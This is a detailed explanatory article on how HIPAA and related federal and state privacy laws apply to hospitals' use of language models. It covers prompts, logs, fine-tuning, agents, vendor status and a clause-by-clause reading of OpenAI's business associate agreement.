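# Does health privacy law cover clinical language model pipelines?

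## HIPAA's rules and the path of patient data through a language model

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US federal law on the privacy of medical records. It binds hospitals, health insurers and many of the companies that work for them. Hospitals now pass patient records through language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce written replies to written input. A model may summarize a chart, draft a discharge note or find an old laboratory result. Each of these tasks sends patient data through a pipeline that includes the text sent to the model, its answer, the logs, any later training, and any software the model can operate. HIPAA protects the data more strongly at some of these steps than at others.

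The practice is already common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% of 1,342 physicians reported using AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The survey found that 72% used AI for at least one of 17 listed tasks, though not all of those tasks need a language model. Its headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure what their practice offers. Respondents expected AI to help with nine of ten aspects of practice; the exception was patient privacy, where more expected harm than help. Usage records for OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' medical questions, show that its monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

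### The three rules

HIPAA was mostly a law about health insurance, and privacy was secondary. Congress gave itself three years to pass a separate privacy statute and told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write regulations if it didn't. Congress missed the deadline, so HHS published the Privacy Rule in December 2000, after more than 52,000 public comments, and revised it in August 2002, according to the HHS summary of the rule.

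The Privacy Rule sets out when an organization may use or share patient information. It also gives patients rights over their records, such as the right to see and amend them. The Security Rule requires organizations to protect electronic patient information with administrative, physical and technical safeguards, such as risk analysis, access controls and audit records. Because everything in a language model pipeline is electronic, both rules apply to it.

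The Breach Notification Rule came later, from the HITECH Act of 2009, which paid hospitals to move from paper to electronic records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Standards* (2015), the act required notice after a breach of unsecured (unencrypted) patient information. It also made hospitals' contractors directly liable for violations, whereas before they had answered mainly to the hospital under contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2018), an organization that has used or disclosed information in violation of the Privacy Rule must prove either that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces all three rules and refers possible crimes to the Department of Justice.

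### Who is bound, and what information counts

The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, defines HIPAA's key terms in *§ 160.103 Definitions*. A covered entity is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data between formats), or a provider that sends health information electronically in one of HIPAA's standard transactions, such as an insurance claim. Email does not count as such a transaction. A therapist who takes only cash and never files a claim can therefore fall outside HIPAA, even if the practice keeps electronic notes.

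A business associate is a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a covered entity's behalf, and the term includes its subcontractors. HIPAA requires a contract between the covered entity and the business associate, called a business associate agreement (BAA). Many model vendors are business associates, but it is not always obvious which ones.

To count as protected health information (PHI), information must relate to a person's past, present or future health, to care given to that person, or to payment for the care. It must also identify the person, or there must be a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them. PHI can take any form, including speech. The definition excludes school records, employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, and information about people who died more than 50 years ago. Information that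 a hospital has properly de-identified also falls outside the rules.

Under these tests, a physician who asks a model for the usual starting dose of warfarin sends no PHI. If the same physician asks whether the dose suits Mrs. Alvarez in bed 12, both the question and the answer are PHI.

### Use, disclosure and the three purposes

HIPAA distinguishes between using PHI and disclosing it. Under the definitions reproduced in *HIPAA Regulations*, by the law firm Bricker Graydon, use includes sharing, applying, examining or analyzing the information within the organization that maintains it. Disclosure includes releasing the information, transferring it or giving access to it outside that organization. HHS commentary printed beside the definition adds that a transfer from a covered entity to its business associate is a disclosure. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines is therefore only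 using PHI, but one that sends a chart to a model vendor is disclosing it, even if the vendor has signed a BAA and deletes the text a second later.

The Privacy Rule forbids both unless the rule itself permits or requires them or the patient authorizes them in writing. The permission that matters most in daily work covers three purposes, for which a hospital needs no patient authorization:

- Treatment is providing, coordinating or managing a patient's care, including consultations and referrals between providers.
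- Payment is obtaining or giving reimbursement for care, and for insurers also collecting premiums and deciding coverage.
- Health care operations is a longer list of supporting activities: quality assessment, staff evaluation, audits and legal services, certain insurance functions, business planning and general administration.

The law firm Morgan Lewis gives an AI example for each: a first reading of X-ray images for treatment, a check of billing data for errors for payment, and a search for patterns across patient populations for operations. Most uses of psychotherapy notes still need the patient's authorization. A hospital may also disclose PHI for another covered entity's operations, but only for a few reasons, such as quality review or fraud detection, and only if both organizations have or had a relationship with the patient. The permission mainly covers the hospital's own work, which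 matters when a vendor wants to use the data for its own purposes.

A hospital cannot settle the purpose once for a whole tool, because people use the same tool for different purposes. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted 80,465 tasks by the user's purpose in Scout, an assistant that Duke University's health system built to search and summarize charts. Direct clinical care accounted for 92.5% of tasks, administrative work for 1.1%, and quality, safety or compliance for 1.0%. Another 2.1%, or 1,714 tasks, served clinical research or registries, and research is not one of the three purposes. The Privacy Rule puts research among its public-interest purposes, which have their own conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) counts 12 of them. Two clinicians could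 therefore give Scout nearly the same instruction and need different legal grounds for it.

### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a hospital sends 2,000 chart-summary requests a day to a vendor's model. Later it fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on 100,000 clinical notes. Finally it gives an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, access to its record system. The scale is plausible, since Duke averaged about 243 tasks a day over eleven months, with use rising steeply at the end.

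| Step | Form of the data | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A line or two of text, tied to an open chart | Hospital |
| Retrieved records | Notes, results and medication lists copied from the record system | Hospital |
| Prompt | One long text containing the question and the records | Vendor, often on a cloud company's machines |
| Output | New text about the patient | Vendor, then hospital |
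| Log | Stored prompts and outputs, with user, time and patient | Hospital, vendor or both |
| Fine-tuning | A file of 100,000 notes, then a changed model | Whoever runs the training and whoever stores the model |
| Tool calls | Short commands, and the record data they bring back | Hospital, vendor and any company running the agent software |

When a physician opens a chart and types "summarize this admission", the software links the request to an identified patient, even though the words themselves identify nobody. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes a similar assistant at Stanford's hospitals, ChatEHR, in which the chat window automatically takes the clinician's login and the current patient from the record system.

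Next the software fetches records, which greatly increases the amount of text. ChatEHR pulls most of its data in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, and rearranges it into text that a model handles well. The fetching service also caches frequently accessed patterns, which can create another short-lived copy. Scout works in several rounds, searching notes, laboratory results, medications, pathology and imaging reports. Duke's median task used 0.39 million tokens for ordinary users and 0.63 million for the heaviest fifth. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. These totals cover whole tasks, so they can count the same passage more than once. At Duke's lower median, the invented hospital would process about 780 million tokens a day, nearly all of them from text that no clinician typed. Up to this point the data has stayed within the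 hospital, and HIPAA classes this handling as a use.

The software then combines the question, the records and some standing instructions into a prompt, which is all the text sent to the model in one request. The hospital makes a disclosure each time it sends a prompt to an outside vendor, and a single question can produce several disclosures. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that ChatEHR chooses a model according to the length of the record and, if the record is too long, splits it into chunks for parallel processing. An earlier Stanford tool, SecureGPT, offers 18 models from five developers inside the organization's own secure cloud. Who holds the prompt therefore depends on where each model runs rather than on its brand name. The vendor's machines must hold the text at least while they compute the answer, and what they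 keep afterwards depends on settings and the contract.

The output is new information about the patient, and some of it may be wrong. Shah and colleagues estimated that ChatEHR's summaries contained on average 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. A false diagnosis attached to a real name still relates to that person's health. HIPAA's definition of PHI does not depend on whether the information is true, so an invented detail needs the same protection as a correct one.

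The prompts and responses are also logged, though users seldom see the log. Scout records every task as an event tied to one user, one patient, one response and one set of citations. After a security review found that audit logging had to be independently verifiable, Duke routed prompts and responses into a dedicated store for PHI. Hospitals have good reasons to keep such logs, such as tracing errors, but then find further uses for them. Scout's users had to acknowledge that Duke would log their activity for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. For their study, Yeh and colleagues used a second language model to classify 46,485 distinct user instructions from the logs. At Stanford, researchers analyze anonymized ChatEHR logs to learn what clinicians ask for. In each case, text from a request made for a patient's care is reused for something else, and the hospital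 needs to check again which purpose applies.

Fine-tuning changes the form of the data more than any other step. The hospital first assembles a training file, in this case 100,000 notes, which is a set of medical records for as long as it exists. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that its predictions fit the notes better. The weights don't store the notes as readable documents that can be looked up by patient, but models sometimes memorize passages of their training text, and a user can then recover them from the output. If the vendor does the training, it may hold both the file and the weights. If the hospital trains the model on its own machines, it may hold both but later share the weights.

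In an agent, the model itself chooses which data moves. It writes a structured command, for instance to search a given patient's potassium results since March. Ordinary software runs the command against the record system and returns the result to the model in its next prompt. The model may then issue more commands until it finishes. A single instruction from a nurse can therefore lead to a series of uses and disclosures that nobody listed beforehand. Scout's multi-step retrieval already works similarly within one patient's chart. An agent with wider permissions could also search across patients or write to the record, for example by placing an order.

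### Rules that name no model

The HIPAA rules do not mention models, prompts or weights. They impose duties on covered entities and business associates that handle protected health information (PHI), whatever technology they use. This works well for most of the pipeline. A prompt full of clinical notes, or a log of such prompts, is electronic PHI, just as a faxed chart is PHI on paper. HHS did not need a new rule to cover them.

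One difficulty is that HIPAA's definitions limit who must follow the Privacy Rule. In commentary reprinted by Bricker Graydon, HHS acknowledged when it wrote the rule that its authority under the statute extends only to the listed kinds of organization. When PHI lawfully goes to someone outside that group, the rule generally no longer applies to it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. HIPAA can therefore protect a sentence about a patient on a hospital's server but not the same sentence on another company's server.

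The regulations give no test for whether a model's weights contain identifiable patient information. They arguably do if the right question makes the model reproduce part of a patient's note, even though a file of weights looks nothing like a record about anyone. Practitioners hedge even on the more basic point that running PHI through an AI system is a "use"; Morgan Lewis writes only that it "may" be one. That seems overcautious for prompts, since the definition expressly includes analysis, but the hedge is easier to understand for a model that finished training a year ago.

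In January 2025, HHS proposed an update to the Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the proposal would require organizations to keep a technology inventory that identifies any AI handling electronic PHI, and HHS states in it that the Security Rule governs electronic PHI in AI training data and in algorithms. That is the closest HHS has come to addressing weights, but the proposal does not explain how to tell whether a trained algorithm contains PHI. The law firm McGuireWoods observed that OCR asked for comments on AI but did not propose new protections, expecting organizations to follow the existing rules. The proposal is not yet binding, and HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* page states that the current Security Rule remains in effect during the rulemaking. In March 2026,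 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open issue for Congress how the Privacy Rule and the federal rules on human-subjects research apply to health data that researchers reuse to develop and train AI.

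## Deciding whether a tool and its maker are covered

HIPAA applies to organizations, so the same model can be covered when a hospital uses it but not when a patient runs it on a phone. Coverage usually depends on three questions, taken in order: whether the organization using the tool is a covered entity, whether the tool's maker handles PHI on that organization's behalf, and whether an exception applies to the maker. None of these can be answered from a vendor's advertising. HHS does not certify products as "HIPAA compliant", and a company that uses the phrase may still refuse to sign a BAA for the version a hospital wants.

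### The three questions

Nearly every hospital bills insurers electronically and is therefore a covered entity. Life insurers, drug makers, fitness companies and most employers can hold detailed medical information without being covered entities, and a vendor that works only for them has no HIPAA duties. A billing company is not a covered entity either, but if it works for hospitals, HIPAA also applies to its suppliers, so a vendor should check who its customers work for.

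The definition of a business associate in 45 CFR 160.103 determines whether the maker handles PHI on the hospital's behalf. The company must handle PHI for a covered entity, be outside that entity's workforce, and perform a function that the HIPAA rules regulate. The listed functions include claims processing, data analysis, quality assurance and billing. A company that summarizes charts for a hospital meets all three conditions. A separate clause adds lawyers, accountants, consultants and similar advisers whose services involve receiving PHI.

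A company that meets the definition of a business associate becomes one when it receives its first record, whether or not it has signed a business associate agreement. Without a signed agreement, the hospital is in violation, and the company still has its own duties under the rules.

In October 2016 HHS applied the definition of a business associate to cloud companies, in guidance that remains the official text closest to a model vendor's situation. The law firm Mintz (2016) reported that HHS counts a cloud provider as a business associate when a covered entity, or another business associate, engages it to process or store electronic PHI. HHS includes providers that hold only encrypted records and have no key, rejecting some providers' argument that this put them outside the definition. A provider that cannot read the records can still lose them, damage them or make them unavailable, and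 the Security Rule guards against all three.

Model vendors have an even weaker argument that the law does not cover them, because a model ordinarily needs readable text, so the vendor's machines decrypt the prompt before the model processes it. Some vendors now run models inside sealed hardware that their own staff cannot inspect. This improves security but does not change the vendors' legal status, because HHS treats even a host that cannot read any of the data as covered.

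### Exceptions, and why deleting the prompt is not one

The conduit exception covers companies that only carry information, such as the postal service or an internet provider. A carrier may come across PHI by chance or hold it briefly during delivery, but it has no routine need to look at it. The legal blog Password Protected (2016) explained that the exception applies only to "transient" PHI, which rules out cloud storage. OCR had already obtained $2.7 million and a corrective action plan from a covered entity that kept electronic PHI on a cloud server without a proper BAA.

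A model vendor remains a business associate even under zero data retention, a setting many vendors offer. The vendor then stores neither the prompt nor the output after returning the answer, which reduces what can leak later. It might argue that the word "transient" in the conduit exception covers it, because PHI passes through its machines in seconds. But a conduit delivers the message it was given, whereas the hospital pays a model vendor to analyze the message and return a different one. HHS has not addressed language models by name here, but it is hard to find a reading of the exception that would fit one.

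A network operator that carries an encrypted prompt between the hospital and the model is a conduit rather than a business associate. A gateway service that opens the prompt to choose a model, block certain words or record usage needs routine access to PHI, which makes it a business associate even if it saves none of it.

The definition also excludes a provider who receives PHI to treat the patient. A telehealth practice whose clinicians take over a patient's care can use this exception. Producing output that helps a clinician decide does not by itself qualify a software company for it.

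### Tools a hospital buys or runs itself

Suppose the invented hospital buys its chart summarizer from a startup. The startup sends each prompt to a large developer's model, which runs on a third company's cloud. All three companies are business associates. The hospital signs a BAA with the startup, the startup signs one with the developer, and the developer signs one with the cloud company. HIPAA does not require the hospital to contract with the developer or the cloud company. The hospital should still ask who they are, because if one agreement is missing, a company will hold PHI without having agreed to limits on how it uses the data.

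The answer is different for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the hospital runs the model on its own servers, the developer receives no PHI and is not a business associate. HHS has long held that selling software does not make the vendor a business associate, but that hosting it for the hospital or viewing patient data while fixing a fault does.

The servers must be the hospital's own. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing Issued by HHS*, HHS's guidance applies to cloud providers that are legally separate from the covered entity. If a hospital rents a machine in a cloud company's building, the cloud company is therefore a business associate, even if the hospital administers the machine and holds every encryption key. A hospital group's technology subsidiary can also be a business associate if it is separately incorporated and runs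 the servers. Support arrangements are easier to miss. If the software sends its maker a crash report that contains the last prompt, the maker has received PHI.

A hospital that hosts a model itself doesn't disclose prompts to a vendor or need a business associate agreement (BAA) with one, but its own staff must do all of the security work, including risk analysis, access control, logging and patching. A small hospital may well protect patients better by sending prompts to a competent vendor under a good BAA than by running a model on a server that nobody maintains.

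### Public chatbots

A resident physician pastes a discharge note into a public chatbot from a personal account and asks for a shorter version. The resident belongs to the hospital's workforce, so the hospital has disclosed PHI to a company with which it has no BAA. The disclosure is a problem because of who received the PHI, even though its purpose was probably permitted. Deleting the chat afterwards does not undo the disclosure, and switching off training on chats does not prevent it. Removing the patient's name may not be enough, since the dates and record numbers in the note can also identify the patient.

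The chatbot company's status is less certain. It holds PHI, but its user accepted consumer terms, and it may not know that a hospital is involved. One can argue that it serves the resident as a private customer and so is not a business associate. But it is also arguably processing PHI for the hospital's purposes at the request of the hospital's staff, which is close to the wording of the definition. Under HHS's cloud guidance, a cloud provider that did not know it was holding PHI has a defense if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The hospital has made an improper disclosure either way.

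Some vendors let users accept a BAA online. An employed clinician usually cannot accept one for the hospital, because the hospital is the covered entity and decides who signs for it, but a physician who owns a practice can accept one for the practice. The cash-only therapist does not violate HIPAA by pasting a note, though professional confidentiality and state law still apply.

When the patient uploads the same discharge note, HIPAA does not apply to the chatbot company, because the company is working for the patient, who is not a covered entity. The hospital acted properly in handing over the record, because patients have a right to it. The hospital's copy is still PHI, but the company's identical copy is consumer data, which is covered by different laws. If the patient sends the chatbot's summary to a doctor who files it in the chart, the filed copy becomes PHI, but the company's copy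 does not.

In 2016 HHS told app developers that HIPAA does not cover an app the patient chooses, even if a doctor suggested it. A developer becomes a business associate when a provider hires it to supply the app to patients as part of the provider's own service. The definition of business associate in 45 CFR 160.103 also includes companies that offer a personal health record on a covered entity's behalf. A chatbot that a vendor runs inside a hospital's patient portal is therefore normally subject to HIPAA, though a patient may see little difference between it and a consumer chatbot.

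### One company with both kinds of product

Many AI companies sell to hospitals and to the public, sometimes with the same model behind both products. Such a company is a business associate only for its work on behalf of covered entities. In its 2016 guidance, HHS concluded that a similar developer's consumer version could stay outside HIPAA as long as the developer kept the health information from the two versions separate. A language model company has to separate more than user accounts, because shared log stores, review teams and training files can mix hospital prompts with consumer chats.

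In November 2026 HHS wrote a version of this distinction into the Privacy Rule. It published the amendments on November 19 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848), and they take effect on January 19, 2027 (Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*, B-338944). Covered entities then have another 180 days, until mid-July 2027, to comply. Organizations get a longer transition period for changing qualifying business associate agreements, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

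HHS designed the amendments before hospitals had chatbots, mainly to help patients get their records and to help organizations coordinate care. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination* dates the published proposal to January 21, 2021, and Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, counted five years, 11 months and six days from the initial proposal to the final rule. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reported that OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said she was "convinced" that the rule would enable better sharing and coordination.

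The main change for patients is that a covered entity must answer a request for records as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, down from 30, although it can extend the deadline once. The rule also defines an electronic health record broadly enough to include imaging, laboratory and billing data. Patients can have their electronic records sent to a personal health application for free if the covered entity can produce them in the form the application uses.

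Pennic summarizes the definition of a personal health application as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Examples include tools in Medicare's app library and apps that retrieve records for individuals through TEFCA, a national framework for exchanging health records. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) distinguishes apps used primarily by or for the individual from products acting for a health care organization. This distinction applies to individual products and requests, so the same company can act for a patient in one case and for a health care organization in another.

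Suppose a company offers a consumer chatbot and a chart summarizer for hospitals. A patient who asks a hospital to send records to the chatbot is exercising a personal right of access. The hospital has 15 days to respond, and the company needs no BAA because it is not working for the hospital. When the hospital sends the same records to the summarizer, it is disclosing PHI to a business associate, and the BAA limits what the company may do with them. The company cannot use the patient's request to obtain records for the summarizer, or treat records the hospital sent for the summarizer as if the patient had provided them.

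Companies have a reason to blur the two. At a conference panel covered by Health Data Management, Lisa Bari of the data company Innovaccer objected to firms that speak of patient access while selling products built mainly for transactions between health care organizations. Kristen Valdes, who founded the health app company b.well, welcomed the rule and called a request through a patient's own app a "first party request". She described using more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. Both executives sell products that depend on access to records, but the problem Valdes described is real, and a chatbot that could read the records from all of those portals at once would be useful to such a family.

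The definition that HHS proposed in 2021 also required that the information be managed primarily for the individual, not for another party such as the app's developer. Under that wording, an app that existed mainly to collect training data would not qualify. Its developer would lose the special route to the records but would still fall outside HIPAA, because it would not be working for a covered entity. The new rule makes HIPAA's boundary clearer, but it will probably also result in more records leaving HIPAA's protection.

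### Federal consumer law

Congress knew in 2009 that websites were collecting health records outside HIPAA. It chose to require notice of breaches and put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, in charge. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), the text of the latest amendments, describes this history. The rule applies to vendors of personal health records, related companies and their service providers, and the FTC began enforcing it in February 2010. It does not apply to a company acting as a HIPAA business associate, so a company with two products may have to follow two different breach rules.

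In its 2021 statement *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices*, the FTC admitted that it had never enforced the rule and that many companies seemed to misunderstand it. The FTC interpreted the rule broadly, counting a health app's developer as a "health care provider" because the developer furnishes health care services or supplies. The FTC took this definition from the same part of federal law as HIPAA, but meeting it does not by itself make a developer a HIPAA covered entity, because a provider must also conduct standard electronic transactions to become one.

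The statement also explained that a company commits a "breach of security" when it discloses sensitive health information without the user's authorization, even if no intruder is involved. A chatbot company that deliberately passed health conversations to an advertiser without permission would have to notify its users, as it would after a hack.

A product counts as a personal health record if it can draw information from multiple sources. The FTC gave the example of a blood sugar app that gets health information only from what the user types in but gets other information from elsewhere. The 2024 amendments wrote this reading into the rule, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, and extended "health care services or supplies" to online services that provide mechanisms to track diseases, diagnoses or treatment. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, gives the example of an app that records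 a user's mental state and could sync with a sleep monitor. The app is a personal health record even for a user who owns no monitor, because it is able to connect to one.

A chatbot with a health section that imports hospital records and data from a watch easily fits this description. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case when someone pastes in a single lab result. It can draw on several sources, but its maker could argue that it offers no mechanism for tracking health. That argument becomes weaker the more the product remembers from earlier conversations.

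Even where the rule applies, it mainly requires companies to give notice after a breach. It gives patients no right to correct or delete what they uploaded, and it does not stop a company from training on health conversations if users have authorized it. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices under its general statute, so it could pursue a company that trained on medical uploads after promising not to. Enforcement would be much harder if the company had made no such promise.

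### Washington, California and Texas

State law fills some of this gap, though the approach varies by state. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 regulates the data itself. A company needs a consumer's consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorization to sell it. Consumers can have their data deleted and sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act also covers inferences drawn from other information, so a chatbot's conclusion that a user is pregnant can count as health data even if the user never mentioned a pregnancy. The act exempts PHI covered by HIPAA.

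California has extended its medical privacy law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, to some software companies. A business has the duties of a health care provider if it offers software designed to maintain medical information so that people can manage it or use it in their care. The word "designed" fits a chatbot's dedicated health section much better than a general chatbot that happens to receive a scan report.

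Texas's medical privacy law defines "covered entity" more broadly than HIPAA does. It applies to almost anyone who collects, analyzes, stores or comes into possession of PHI, whether or not they bill an insurer. They must train their staff, and they must get authorization before disclosing PHI electronically unless the disclosure is for a purpose such as treatment or payment. Because the law uses HIPAA's definition of PHI, an uploaded hospital record fits it more easily than symptoms that a user types in.

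HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force, so a hospital in Houston or Los Angeles has to comply with both federal and state law. A national chatbot company may owe different duties to users in different states, even if they upload the same kind of document.

### Whether Congress should extend the law

*Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Senate's health committee advanced a bill in August 2026 that would create HIPAA-like rules for data from wearable devices and health apps. The bill still needed a vote of the full Senate. The argument for such a law is that a leaked diagnosis can lead to someone losing a job or a relationship, no matter who leaks it. Few patients who upload a discharge note know that doing so changes its legal protection.

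The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, has long argued that companies should collect and use personal data only as needed to provide the service a person asked for, which is a stricter principle than consent. Under this principle, a chatbot company could read an uploaded note to answer the patient's question, but generally could not train a model on the note, even if its terms of service allowed that.

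The American Hospital Association, the largest hospital trade group, argued against wider coverage in a lawsuit filed in November 2023. HHS had told hospitals in guidance that tracking software could disclose PHI when it linked a visitor's internet address to a public page about a specific illness. The association argued that HHS had exceeded the statute, since the visitor might be a student or a worried relative. It also warned that hospitals would lose analytics, mapping and translation tools that help people find care. A federal court in Texas vacated that part of the guidance in June 2024.

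The lawsuit concerned the limits of HHS's existing powers, so it is a weak argument against a new statute for consumer companies. It does show that health data is hard to define by what someone reads or asks. A chatbot question about chemotherapy may come from a patient, a nurse or a novelist, and a law that treats all three alike will impose burdens even where there is little health information to protect.

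A "HIPAA-like" law could also protect users less than they might expect. If Congress let chatbot companies use and share data as freely as hospitals can for treatment, payment and operations, and also overrode state law, users in Washington State could have less control over their uploads than they do now.

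## Reading the business associate agreement

The business associate agreement (BAA) largely determines what a vendor may do with a hospital's records. Most BAAs with model vendors cover only certain services in certain configurations. A hospital can therefore have a signed BAA with a vendor and still disclose PHI improperly by using one of the vendor's products that the agreement doesn't cover.

### What the agreement must contain

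Under 45 CFR 164.504(e), the contract must set out how the vendor may and must use and disclose PHI, and must let the hospital end the contract if the vendor violates a material term. The vendor has to promise to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the contract or the law allows
- apply safeguards, and follow the Security Rule for electronic PHI
- report any use or disclosure outside the contract, including breaches
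- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions
- help the hospital give patients access to their records, correct them and account for disclosures
- follow the Privacy Rule whenever it carries out one of the hospital's own duties under that rule
- open its books and practices on PHI to HHS
- return or destroy all PHI at the end of the contract if that is feasible, and otherwise keep protecting it

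Most of these promises suit a language model service well enough. The last is easy to keep for a log, which the vendor can delete, but much harder for a model the vendor has trained on the hospital's notes.

With two exceptions, the regulation also bars a BAA from authorizing a vendor to do anything with PHI that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do. For example, a hospital may not sell patient notes to an advertiser without the patients' authorization, so a clause allowing the vendor to sell them would not make the sale lawful.

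### What the vendor may do for itself

One exception lets the contract permit the vendor to use PHI for its own "proper management and administration" and to meet its legal responsibilities. Investigating an intrusion clearly qualifies. The vendor may disclose PHI to someone else for these purposes only if the law requires it, or if the recipient gives assurances of confidentiality and agrees to report any breach. The regulation doesn't define management and administration, and much of the dispute over training on PHI is about whether the phrase covers improving a product.

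The other exception is data aggregation, which lets a vendor that serves several hospitals combine their PHI to produce analyses for those hospitals' own operations. For instance, the vendor could compare how often its chart summaries leave out a drug allergy at each of 12 hospitals and report the results to all of them. Pooling the same notes to build a product for drug companies would not qualify, because that would serve the vendor's business.

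HHS treats de-identification as a use of PHI, so the vendor needs permission for it in the BAA. HIPAA no longer applies to properly de-identified data, and the vendor can keep it, sell it or train on it unless the contract forbids that. One short clause can therefore let a vendor de-identify a hospital's whole archive and use the resulting data outside HIPAA. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises covered entities to watch for de-identification and aggregation permissions, which many AI vendors now write into their BAAs. A hospital that wants de-identified data only for a quality report should state that limit in the clause that permits de-identification.

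### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

OpenAI has published a complete agreement online. Its version number, 111124, appears to stand for November 11, 2024. The agreement consists of a Healthcare Addendum and an attached BAA, which supplement OpenAI's general services agreement. If the documents conflict, the BAA prevails over the addendum, and the addendum prevails over the services agreement.

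The definition of "Eligible Services" does most of the work. It names two products: ChatGPT Enterprise and the "Zero Retention API". An API is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests directly to the model. OpenAI can add other services in writing. The customer may send PHI only through eligible services, and the addendum lists what falls outside them:

- third-party services, such as plugins, custom chatbots made by others, and shared links
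- API requests from an account for which OpenAI has not activated zero retention
- API requests to an endpoint, meaning a web address for one type of request, that does not support zero retention

An organization can easily meet the definition in one account but not in another. If the hospital's developers open a second account for testing and copy real charts into it, they send PHI outside the agreement, even though the model and the company are the same.

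The BAA uses HIPAA's definition of PHI but limits it to information that OpenAI "receives from Customer". HIPAA's definition of a business associate also covers information that the company creates. Read literally, the contract's promises about PHI might not extend to a summary written by the model, because OpenAI created it. Elsewhere the BAA permits OpenAI to "create" PHI, which suggests that the drafters did not intend such a narrow definition. OpenAI's duties under HIPAA would apply either way, but a hospital negotiating its own agreement should ask for the words "creates, receives, maintains or transmits".

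OpenAI may process PHI to perform its obligations and exercise its rights under the whole agreement, and as otherwise permitted by law. Some of those rights are in the services agreement, so a reader cannot tell from the BAA alone what OpenAI may do. The management and administration clause follows the regulation closely. The addendum and BAA contain no clause on de-identification, data aggregation or training models on customer data. Under HHS's approach, a vendor may not de-identify PHI without permission, but a hospital would be safer with an express prohibition, in case someone later argues that OpenAI's "rights" include that permission.

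Several clauses make the customer responsible for work it might expect the vendor to do. Both parties agree that whatever PHI the customer sends is the minimum OpenAI needs, so the customer has to decide what to leave out. The customer also has to match each output to the right patient, test the service for accuracy in its own use cases, train its staff, and ensure that only people with the required qualifications use the output in health care. It may not present the output as a human's work.

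The customer also warrants that it has not agreed to any restriction on PHI that might affect OpenAI's use of it. HIPAA lets patients ask for such restrictions. If the hypothetical hospital has promised a patient that no outside vendor will see her chart, running that chart through the summarizer would break both that promise and the hospital's warranty to OpenAI.

The hospital also remains responsible for handling patients' requests to see or correct their records. The parties agree that OpenAI holds no "designated record set", HIPAA's term for the medical, billing and similar records that an organization uses to make decisions about people. If a patient writes to OpenAI, the company only has to forward the request. This arrangement is reasonable for a service that returns an answer and deletes it, but less so if a care team keeps its only copy of a treatment plan in a ChatGPT project, because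 the plan could then be part of the record that the patient has a right to see.

OpenAI promises to report improper disclosures and security incidents "promptly", but doesn't specify a number of days. When the contract ends, OpenAI must certify that it has returned or destroyed all PHI, but only if the customer asks in writing, so a hospital should plan to make that request.

The addendum caps OpenAI's total liability under it at $1 million or three times the customer's charges over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The clause does not cap the customer's liability. For a hospital that spends $250,000 a year, the cap would be $1 million, or $10 per patient if a breach affects 100,000 patients.

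### The newer version

OpenAI's 2026 documents belong to a successor to the 2024 text, called the Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum, so a hospital signing now should check each clause above against the copy it receives. The addendum incorporates OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), dated July 9, and a web page, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, lists what the agreement covers. The table compares the 2024 text with the guide and with the web page as it stood in late November 2026.

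| Point | Addendum, Nov. 2024 | Guide, July 2026 | Web page, Nov. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plans covered | Enterprise | Healthcare, Clinicians, and Enterprise or Education with a "Regulated Workspace" | Healthcare, Clinicians, Enterprise with a Regulated Workspace, and a FedRAMP edition for government |
| API | Zero retention only | Any of four "Modified Retention" settings | Modified Retention, unless OpenAI specifies otherwise |
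| Plugins and connections | Excluded | Excluded from Codex Local, the coding agent on a user's own machine | Plugins covered, but not necessarily the outside service they connect to |
| Web search | No specific term | Excluded from Codex Local | Covered in ChatGPT, using OpenAI's own index |
| Codex in the cloud | No specific term | Excluded | Covered |
| Early-access and other uncovered features | No specific term | Early-access features | Improved memory, event-triggered tasks, and browser or network access for cloud work |
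| Training on customer data | No clause | No clause | No clause |

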